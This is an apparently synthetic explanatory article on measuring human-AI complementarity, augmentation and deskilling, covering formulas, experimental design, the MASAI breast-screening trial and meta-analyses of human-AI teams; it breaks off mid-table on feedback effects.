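# Measuring whether AI systems complement human ability or replace it

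## What it means for AI to complement or replace a person's ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help people write software, plan medical treatment, draft contracts and answer customers' questions. Research on human-AI collaboration measures how this help affects the work and the people who do it. An AI system complements a person's ability when the two together do better than either could alone. It replaces that ability when the result is the same whether or not the person is skilled. The research draws on experimental psychology, economics, medicine and human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people operate machines.

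*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed an AI system for planning cancer radiotherapy through its first twelve months of routine use in a North American hospital group with five sites. Dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how to aim radiation at a tumour and away from healthy tissue, adjusted draft plans made by the software. Planning became 15% faster and the plans became slightly better. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to build a plan from scratch without the software. They did, but it took them longer than it used to.

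This is weak evidence of lost skill, because it comes from an informal exercise with a couple of people and no comparison with colleagues who had kept working by hand. But it does show why the usual figures can mislead. A hospital administrator, looking at the gains, asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

The administrator's figures describe the dosimetrist and the software working together. They don't show whether the dosimetrist still adds anything to the plan or whether the software would have done as well alone. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two once she had seen the AI's. The figures also don't show whether her own ability has changed in the meantime.

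### What the person adds to the result

Answering the first question requires comparing results on the same tasks under three conditions: the human alone, the AI alone, and the two working as a team. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone. Complementarity is harder to reach because the team has to do better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Many papers call this synergy. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, call it complementary team performance and report that researchers have rarely observed it.

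Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, writes the stricter test as a formula:

C = w − max(w_H, w_AI)

Here w is the team's score, w_H the score of the human alone and w_AI the score of the AI alone. Complementarity exists when C is above zero. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 cases in 100 correctly, the AI alone 90, and the two together 85. This is augmentation, because the doctor gains 15 points from the AI. But C is −5, because the doctor would have got five more cases right by accepting all the AI's answers.

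Substitution means that the AI does the part the person used to do, so the result no longer depends on the person's ability. It can happen alongside augmentation. For example, a beginner who pastes in the AI's answer gets a far better result than she could have produced herself, but anyone else who pasted it in would have got the same result.

Heydari also gives an example of how these gaps can hide a decline in a person's ability. Over some period, assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 and the person's unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, while the AI alone stays at 75. The team's advantage over the person alone grows from 10 points to 15, even though both perform worse. C stays at 10 because the team is now compared with the AI's 75, which is higher than the person's 70.

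### What happens to the person's own ability

Unaided competence is what a person can do on a task without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) labels it K₀ before a period of AI use and K₁ afterwards, with the change ΔK = K₁ − K₀. The paper distinguishes this competence from Y, the immediate output, such as an essay or code. K has to cover whether the skill lasts and whether it carries over to new problems. Psychologists of learning have long known that Y and ΔK can move in opposite directions. Practice that feels harder, in which people recall more and correct more of their own errors, often produces more lasting learning. An assistant that takes over this effort may therefore raise Y while lowering ΔK.

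Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, which is different from never having acquired it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes both cases in the accounting department of an IT services firm in Finland. For over a decade, the firm had used specialised software, without AI, to calculate how its fixed assets lost value. It dropped the software in 2015. The balance sheet later stopped matching because for two years nobody had carried out a step that the software had performed without the accountants knowing. One accountant had done this work by hand before the software came and had forgotten how. Another had started after the software came and had never learned. These findings rest on interviews with three employees, but the distinction matters for any measurement because both accountants would score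 alike on a test given only at the end.

Medical writers have names for these cases. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the terms deskilling, never-skilling (a person doesn't develop a skill because the AI does the work that would have taught it) and mis-skilling (a person learns something wrong from faulty AI output). "Deskilling" also has an older sense, which El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) give first in *Deskilling dilemma*. In that sense, it means a reduction in the skill a task requires, which can happen without the people doing the task losing any skill.

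Not every drop in a score amounts to deskilling. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation (2025)* reports a four-week study in which people judged true and false information with and without AI support. Their unaided accuracy right after using the AI fell from week to week. Their accuracy at the start of later sessions did not fall as much, so they had recovered at least partly between sessions.

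Losing an ability is also different from losing a job. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* mentions the two together, with archers, scribes and secretaries as examples, but an archer whom gunpowder put out of work could still shoot. The two Finnish accountants stayed employed after software took over part of their skill. When the software was gone, one of them spent most of her time on the task she had forgotten. Employment figures would have shown no change in either year.

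### Why one answer does not give the other

A person adds to the result when the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. This is separate from whether the person keeps their unaided ability, and all four combinations occur in everyday life.

| | Unaided ability kept | Unaided ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Person adds to the result | A good speller uses a spelling checker, rejects its wrong corrections, and still spells well with a pen. | A driver overrules satellite navigation when she knows that a street market has closed the road, but can no longer find her way across town without it. |
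| Person adds nothing | A strong chess player copies a program's moves unchanged in an online game, and plays at a club without it every week. | A phone owner taps a friend's name to call, and has forgotten the number he used to dial from memory. |

The driver is the least familiar of the four cases and probably the most important for work. She improves the joint result, so a test of the team would count her as a success, but she has lost some of her own skill. Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that satellite navigation has eroded people's navigation skills. The chess player is the reverse case, because he adds nothing to a human-machine team, which chess players call a centaur, but plays as well as ever. The table does not rank the cases from better to worse, and hardly anybody is troubled by forgetting phone numbers.

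Using AI does not by itself determine whether it complements or replaces a person's ability. Some of the cancer clinicians took steps to maintain their own skills. One made at least one plan a week without the software, and a physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output before running it. Experiments have also had mixed results. In the randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps? (2026)*, participants who had used an assistant did no worse once it was removed, and those with less education did modestly better than similar people who had never had it. The test came soon after participants used the AI, so it does not show what months of use would do.

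### Bainbridge's argument

Over a longer period the two questions do become connected. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. This usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

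Monitoring an automated process and taking it over both depend on skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people seldom use it. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the situation requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated systems were former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

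Her remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. The clinician who made one plan a week by hand had much the same idea.

Bainbridge argued from general knowledge about skill and measured no decline herself. Her argument also assumes that someone will need the old skill again, but Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes a surgeon who feared his younger colleagues could not do open surgery, which they never came to need. Still, later work is consistent with the mechanism she described. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The accounting firm also fits the mechanism. In a follow-up, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen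 and colleagues (2023) concluded that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss of skill.

### Why a test of the AI alone is not enough

Most AI benchmarks consist of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the AI's answers, so they provide one of the three scores that the first question requires. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 80. The AI's benchmark score is 90 whether or not the person knows the ten answers it gets wrong. If she knows them, a team that always used the correct partner's answer could score 100, but if she misses those ten as well, she can't correct them.

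A benchmark that tests only the model can't show how using it affects what people can do afterwards, because no person takes part. In a school experiment, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with OpenAI's GPT-4 or without AI. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI performs, what remains?* that students with unrestricted access scored 17% lower than students without AI on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used the same model through an interface that gave hints instead of solutions, and largely avoided this loss. The effect on what students could do afterwards therefore differed between the two groups, even though the model and its benchmark scores were the same.

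Scoring the team instead of the AI would not have exposed the problem, because the students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice than the students without AI. Riva and colleagues make the general point that performing well with assistance is not the same as retaining competence.

### Control groups and effect sizes

This research often uses a control group, which consists of people who go through the same study without the thing being tested. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)*, 85 people had AI help with reading-comprehension problems and 83 did not. Everyone then did three final problems without AI. The people who had lost their AI help solved 76% of these, a figure that is hard to interpret without the control group's 89%. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so that more motivated or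 capable people don't end up mostly in one group.

A control group matters even more over months or years, because people's abilities change even without AI. Suppose a trainee's unaided score rises from 50 to 60 during a year with AI, while the scores of similar trainees without AI rise to 75. Because her score rose, any loss is visible only by comparison with the other trainees. As Heydari points out, taking the AI away shows what she can do now, but not what she could have done had she never used it. Preserved competence therefore means unaided competence after a period of AI use, compared with that of similar people who worked without AI over the same period.

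A before-and-after comparison can also mislead in the other direction. In a well-known colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found fewer growths after they had begun using it than before. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation (2026)* points out that such a comparison can document a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

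Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, then quizzed them on what they had learnt. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Riva and colleagues give the effect size as 0.74, meaning that the averages differed by 0.74 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, and these figures imply one of about 23 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer without AI outscored about 77% of those with it.

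Hedges' g is an effect size with a small correction for studies that have few participants. It lets researchers pool experiments that measured different things, such as minutes in one and correct diagnoses in another. But g depends on the spread of scores as well as the difference between averages. The same 17-point difference would have given a larger g among engineers whose scores were closer together, so a reader should also look for the raw difference.

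## Comparing the person, the AI and the two together

Comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the team works only if everything else stays the same across the three conditions. If the team also had more time or easier questions, its score would reflect those advantages as well as the collaboration.

### Setting up the three conditions

The experiment starts with a set of items, such as questions or X-rays, whose correct answers the researcher knows. Both the person and the AI should get some of them wrong, because if one is nearly perfect, the other has almost nothing to correct. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) needed such items for judging whether AI systems behave safely. They reviewed more than forty existing benchmarks, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that the AI already scored too high. For example, it scored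 95.8% on a benchmark that involved finding back doors hidden in computer code.

The researcher then fixes the answer format and the scoring rule. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks for which a person, a model and an answer key could each supply an answer independently. The AI answers every item by itself. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to work either alone or with the AI, so nobody sees an item twice. Both groups get the same instructions, time and tools, apart from the AI.

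A study can easily end up without random assignment. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants. They can't confirm from their records that people were assigned to conditions at random, so they treat the differences between assisted and unassisted people as observational.

From the three scores, the researcher calculates augmentation (w − w_H) and complementarity (C = w − max(w_H, w_AI)).

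When the measure is errors or minutes, lower is better, so the researcher subtracts the team's figure from the person's or the AI's, whichever is lower.

Augmentation and complementarity can rank the same systems in opposite orders. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the team 69%. People alone scored 81% at identifying birds from photographs, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Augmentation, the team's gain over people alone, was larger for the reviews, at 14 points against 9. But complementarity, the team's gain over whichever scored higher alone, was −4 points for the reviews and +9 for the birds.

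### An example with 100 questions

Suppose that a person and an AI each answer the same 100 questions alone, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Human wrong | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Oracle selection is a hypothetical rule that picks the correct answer whenever the human or the AI has it. Here it would score 50 + 12 + 20 = 82. The AI, the better of the two, scores 70 alone, so perfect selection would add 12 points.

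Suppose the team scores 68. Augmentation is 68 − 62 = 6 points, and complementarity is 68 − 70 = −2. The team could have reached 68 by keeping all 50 correct answers that the human and the AI shared, the human's answer on 4 of the 12 questions that only the human got right, and the AI's answer on 14 of the 20 that only the AI got right. The person would then have corrected four of the AI's errors and overridden six of its correct answers. A team that chooses between the two answers beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than they override correct answers.

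The 12 points follow from a general rule. Let b be the share of questions that both get right, Ω the share that only the human gets right, and R the share that only the AI gets right. The letters Ω and R come from Shi and colleagues, who call these shares the opportunity and the risk of switching from the AI's answer to the human's. The scores are then:

human alone = b + Ω

AI alone = b + R

oracle selection = b + Ω + R

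The better partner scores b plus the larger of Ω and R. Subtracting this from the oracle's score leaves the smaller of the two:

available gain = (b + Ω + R) − (b + max(Ω, R)) = min(Ω, R)

The two individual scores don't determine this gain. A human who answers 62 of 100 questions correctly would add nothing to an AI that answers 70 correctly if the AI's 70 included all of the human's 62. If they never missed the same question, the human would correctly answer all 30 questions that the AI missed, and the gain would be 30 points. If their errors were unrelated, the human would correctly answer about 62% of those 30, for a gain of about 18.6 points.

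The example has a gain of only 12 because the two fail together on 18 questions, compared with 11.4 (38% of 30) if their errors were unrelated. Shi and colleagues call the difference of 6.6 excess joint error, and it lowers both Ω and R by that amount. Researchers therefore need to keep the results for each question, since average scores don't show how far the errors overlap.

A team can also work out an answer that neither member proposed. Hemmer and colleagues call what a team can gain only in this way collaborative potential, and what it can gain by choosing between the two existing answers inherent potential. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI finds no cancer. Once the radiologist sees which part of the image the AI relied on, the two may reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. In the 100-question example, the 18 questions that both got wrong are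 collaborative potential. This potential is harder to realise on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same, so no disagreement prompts the person to look again.

Hemmer and colleagues also measure how much of its potential improvement a team achieves. In their example of 25 decisions, the AI alone makes 13 errors, the human alone 15 and the team 9. The total potential is 13, since a perfect team would remove all of the AI's errors. The human alone gets eight of these cases right, and both get the other five wrong. The team uses the human's correct answer in three of the eight and solves three of the five, but it also gets two cases wrong that the AI had right. The net gain is 4, or 31% of the potential. Comparing only the error totals would not show those two new errors.

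### Mistakes that distort the comparison

The most common mistake is not testing the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to collect results from experiments with generative AI. Of the 1,955 effect sizes collected by October 2026, 171, or about 9%, came with an AI-alone condition. In the 100-question example, an experiment without this condition would show a gain of 6 points, but not that the AI scored higher by itself. Researchers can have good reason to concentrate on augmentation, for instance when the law or safety rules out letting the AI decide alone. But the experiments that do test the AI alone may differ systematically from the others, so we can't assume their results apply to the rest.

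Comparisons can also mislead when the AI working alone has different tools from the AI assisting people. On two of the eight datasets that Shi and colleagues used, the AI alone could search the web, but the AI that assisted people could not. Most of the instructions they checked also didn't tell participants whether they were allowed to search. Under these conditions, the missing search tool could fully explain why a team scores lower than the AI alone on factual questions.

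Some differences between what the person and the AI can see belong in the experiment. Hemmer and colleagues had people estimate house prices with the help of an AI that used a table of data, while the people could also see a photograph of the house. They included the photograph because people at work often know things that the software doesn't. The comparison is fair as long as the person has the photograph both when working alone and when working with the AI.

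A committee usually does better than one person, so the comparison with an AI also depends on how many people contribute to each answer. Suppose each person has a 62% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, independently of the others. A majority vote of three people would be right about 68% of the time, and a vote of seven about 75%. The group of seven would therefore outperform an AI that is right 70% of the time, even though each person's accuracy is still 62%.

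Shi and colleagues ran into this problem. They used the most common answer among several raters as the human answer. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted condition had about seven answers per question because it included ratings left over from an earlier stage, while the assisted conditions had about three. The extra answers made unassisted people look stronger and reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the old ratings.

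Scoring can also differ between conditions by accident. In the same project, a program that read participants' answers accepted only one format. On one dataset, it discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers but 0.08% of those from one assisted group, whose interface kept them to the right format. Most of that group's apparent advantage on the dataset came from the discarded answers.

The last mistake is harder to see because it is in the formula itself, which uses the higher of the two partners' scores as the baseline. Suppose the human, the AI and the team would each get 70% right over an unlimited supply of questions. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points due to chance, and the partner who scores higher has probably been lucky. If chance affects the two partners independently, the higher score averages 72.6%. On average, the team therefore appears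 to fall 2.6 points short even though it is as good as its members.

With 400 questions, this bias halves to 1.3 points. Giving both partners the same questions also reduces it, because an easy set raises both scores. The bias nearly disappears when one partner is much stronger, since luck then rarely changes which one scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues used the better performer as the baseline in their 2024 review, so their average probably makes teams look somewhat worse than they are, mostly because of small experiments in which the human and the AI scored about the same.

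A researcher can avoid the bias by picking the stronger partner on one set of questions and measuring the team's advantage on another. Reporting the team's difference from each partner separately also lets readers see whether the choice of baseline mattered. The opposite bias arises when researchers try several ways for the person and the AI to work together and report only the one that did best on the test questions.

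### Partners, workflows and long-run policies

A test of complementarity compares a team with its own members. Heydari distinguishes this from two comparisons that people easily confuse with it. A workflow comparison compares different ways of organising the work. A policy comparison measures which rule for using AI produces more over several years, including any effects each rule has on people's abilities during that time.

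These comparisons can give different results. Suppose a firm's staff score 62 on the 100 questions without AI and 68 with it, while the AI alone scores 70. Adding the AI improves the firm's workflow, even though complementarity is −2. The firm may have good reasons not to use the AI alone, but it can't claim that its staff improve on the AI's answers.

For the long-run comparison, Heydari adds up performance over time:

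J = expected sum of γᵗ(wₜ − κₜ)

Here wₜ is performance in period t, κₜ is the cost of changing the arrangement in that period, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later periods count for less. Suppose one policy uses AI for everything and scores 90, 86 and 82 over three years as people's skills fade. Another keeps some work for people to practise on and scores 85, 87 and 89. If γ is 0.9 and there are no costs of change, the first policy totals 233.8 and the second 235.4. The first policy would therefore look better in a first-year test, even though it does worse over the three years.

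Each policy needs its own group of people. The groups should start with similar abilities, and each should work under its policy for the whole period. Testing both policies on today's staff would leave out the effect on skills, which is the reason for making a long-run comparison.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden is a good example of a workflow comparison. From April 2021 to December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI, as is standard practice. The second radiologist could see the first's assessment.

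In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw after reading the images without the marks. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

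*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings.

With all the women included, the difference in detection became significant. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted 338 cancers compared with 262, or 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with no significant increase in false positives.

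Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding some that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher, and it did. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

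The trial is strong evidence that the new workflow is at least as good as the old one and needs far less of radiologists' time. It can't establish complementarity, because it had no AI-alone condition and the software never analysed the control group's images. It also had no group with a single radiologist working without AI. It compared two radiologists working without AI with sometimes one and sometimes two radiologists who had AI support.

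The safety analysis gives some indication of what the radiologists added. The software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer. An AI acting alone on the same flag would also have called back the other 301 women. But the analysis came too early to show whether any of the 301 had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

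Other screening studies have tested the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, against 95.2% for the reader. The study compared the AI with only one person and only simulated a workflow in which they shared the reading. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that in a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists. The MASAI workflow could therefore be clearly better than double reading but no better than the AI alone.

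MASAI also did not compare the long-run effects of reading images with and without AI. The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups, so any change in their skills from working with AI would have affected both. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time.

### A philosophical objection

Some philosophers doubt that complementarity should be the standard for judging human-AI teams. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the usual definition makes it a yes-or-no property. The result applies to one task and one set of cases, and getting it requires knowing the correct answers. A doctor seeing a patient doesn't yet know the correct answer, so she can't use complementarity to decide whether to trust herself or the AI.

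The definition also doesn't measure how well the team performs in absolute terms. An unskilled person and a poor AI can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and still perform badly. A good average can hide worse results for one group of patients. If the AI is perfect, no team can outperform it, so complementarity is impossible, even though a person who accepted all its answers would always be right.

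Ferrario and colleagues argue that the measure should still count as evidence about whether a way of working is reliable. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. If a clinic's doctors and software have repeatedly done better together than either did alone, a patient has some reason to accept their next diagnosis, even though nobody can yet check it. How the clinic trains its staff, tests the software and monitors errors also counts as evidence. On this view, complementarity is neither necessary for reliability nor enough to guarantee it.

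One example is Jack, a mathematics student who uses an unreliable chatbot but checks its steps against his textbook and often fixes its mistakes. The chatbot sometimes catches his mistakes too. Jack's classmate Lloyd, who has forgotten his homework, has some reason to accept the answers Jack and the chatbot produce together, but would have little reason to trust the chatbot alone.

Part of the objection is easy to answer, because researchers don't have to report only a yes or a no. C is a number, and Hemmer and colleagues' measures also show how much of the potential a team achieves. Ferrario and colleagues accept this but say their main argument doesn't depend on the yes-or-no form. They also mention a looser definition, in which a team passes if it does at least as well as its better member. This would cover the case of the perfect AI.

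The cost of collaboration needs a further term. Ferrario and colleagues propose a net gain:

net gain = Δ − λc

Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better partner, c is the extra resources, such as time, that working together takes, and λ is the smallest reduction in error an institution requires per unit of c. Suppose a team makes four fewer errors per 100 cases than the AI alone, but needs 200 extra minutes of a specialist's time. If the institution wants at least one fewer error for every 30 extra minutes, λc is 6.7 and the net gain, Δ − λc, is −2.7. The team achieves complementarity, but the institution wouldn't consider the improvement worth the time. Another institution could choose a different λ and reach the opposite conclusion, so Ferrario and colleagues want anyone who claims an efficient gain to state and justify the λ they used.

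The dependence on one task and one set of cases is harder to remove. A team's past results are evidence of its future performance only while the software, the people and the cases stay much the same. The MASAI researchers stored the trial's mammograms so that later versions of the software could analyse them. This would show how well a newer version performs by itself, but not how radiologists would respond to its advice.

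## What the pooled results of team experiments show

A single experiment tests one or a few tasks on one group of people. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many experiments. In two large meta-analyses of human-AI teams, the teams did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### The 2024 review

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it gave scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team, with enough detail to calculate an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They described 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes. Most of the AI systems classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images.

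One experiment can produce several effect sizes, such as when it tests three versions of an AI against the same unassisted group. If that group happens to perform poorly, all three versions look good. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that groups effect sizes by experiment. The model also allows the true effect to differ between experiments, and estimates both its average and how much it varies.

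Augmentation averaged g = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. Complementarity averaged g = −0.23, and this average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 no matter which single experiment or paper was left out.

Teams scored somewhat higher on average than the AI alone (g = 0.30), though the difference was not significant. The negative figure reflects a loss only relative to whichever partner was better at the task, so avoiding that loss requires knowing which partner is better.

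### The automated analysis of 2026

Researchers seldom update reviews because it takes so much work. AutoAnalysis, an automated system that Vaccaro and colleagues built, repeats the whole review process as new papers appear. Unlike the 2024 review, it includes experiments that did not measure how the AI performed alone.

The search began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The software then looked up each accepted paper's references and the papers citing it. The search had produced 15,495 records by 26 October 2026. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, read the full texts, accepted 420 and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.

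The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage (screening abstracts, judging full papers and extracting numbers). They call this a sanity check because the samples were small and they did the checking themselves. A separate agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, checked another 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It disagreed on full papers because it couldn't access the text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

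Thirty papers is a small sample. If one paper in twenty contained an extraction error, a random sample of 30 would include none of the affected papers about 21% of the time. Wrongly rejected papers could be a bigger problem. The screening agent rejected about 13,000 records, and if 1% of those belonged in the analysis, about 130 papers would be missing. A sample of 30 rejected records would probably contain none of them. The missing papers would bias the averages only if their results differed from the rest, but the checks can't show whether they did.

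The table compares the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Complementarity (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

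The two analyses share almost no papers, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real, at least in experiments like these. The complementarity figure for 2026 is lower, but the two intervals overlap a lot, so the difference doesn't show that teams have got worse. The 2026 figure also comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones changes it to −0.20.

In the 2024 review, average complementarity rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction for 2022–23. The 2026 figure does not indicate that the rise continued.

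The augmentation figures may be somewhat too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments showed larger gains, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither analysis found clear signs of this problem in the complementarity figures.

### Who is stronger alone

In the 2024 review, complementarity depended heavily on whether the human or the AI did better alone. It averaged +0.46 when the human was stronger and −0.54 when the AI was, so teams with a stronger AI did worse on average than that AI alone. Augmentation was higher when the AI was stronger (0.74) than when the human was (0.40), and the 2026 analysis also found more augmentation when the AI was stronger.

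The experiment with fake reviews and bird photographs fits this pattern. The team did worse than the AI alone on the reviews, where people alone were weaker than the AI, and did better than either people or the AI alone on the birds, where people were stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A simpler reason may also be that the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review. If people had ignored the AI completely, the bird team would have scored 81%, level with its better member, but the review team would have scored 55%, 18 points below the AI's 73%. A team can therefore reach zero complementarity without using any advice if the human is stronger, but people have to accept a good deal of advice to reach it if the AI is stronger.

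*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the experiment. Each participant judged 30 items. The researchers set the simulated AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups. Some participants also saw notes describing where the AI tended to fail. The team scores of 69% for the reviews and 90% for the birds seem to come from these participants, judging by the differences the paper reports between conditions.

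One of the difficult groups of birds consisted of two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, but people who also saw a note that the AI confused the two species 80% of the time did not do worse. For the reviews, a note that the AI was only 20% accurate on those with more than three exclamation marks didn't improve people's accuracy on them. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it.

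However, people who are more accurate than the AI don't always benefit from its help. In a third task, sorting satellite images, people alone were right about 90% of the time, and AI help didn't significantly change their overall accuracy, with or without the notes. Each condition in these experiments had only 22 to 25 people. The researchers had also told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, when it was right 73% of the time.

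### Type of task and division of labour

The 2024 review separates decision tasks, in which people choose from a set of options or give a number, from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text. Complementarity averaged −0.27 for decisions and +0.19 for creation. The difference between these averages is statistically significant, but the gain for creation is not. That gain is estimated from 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

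Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks may suit teams because they mix inspired and routine work. A person can decide what an image should look like while the AI fills in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task. But part of the difference could also come from how well people and AI perform alone. In the 2026 experiments, they did about equally well alone on creation tasks, while the AI was well ahead on decisions. Both analyses tested one factor at a time, so they can't separate the two explanations.

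If mixed work lowers team performance, teams should do better when each partner has its own part of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance, and their average complementarity of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In one of them, people who edited AI-written summaries did worse than people who wrote their own.

In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had higher augmentation (p = 0.005) and higher complementarity (p = 0.031). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect. The complementarity result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the researchers tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests, and about one in twenty factors with no effect would pass the 0.05 threshold. The tasks that researchers choose to divide may also already suit teams better.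 Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory and want controlled experiments to test them.

### The challenge from Berger and colleagues

Someone who never learns which answers were right has little chance of finding out when to trust an AI. This is the main objection that Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise to the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They checked whether participants in the review's 74 papers had a chance to learn. Participants were told the outcomes of their decisions during the main task in only 10 papers, which contributed 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 questions and no practice.

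Berger and colleagues then compared complementarity with and without feedback. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
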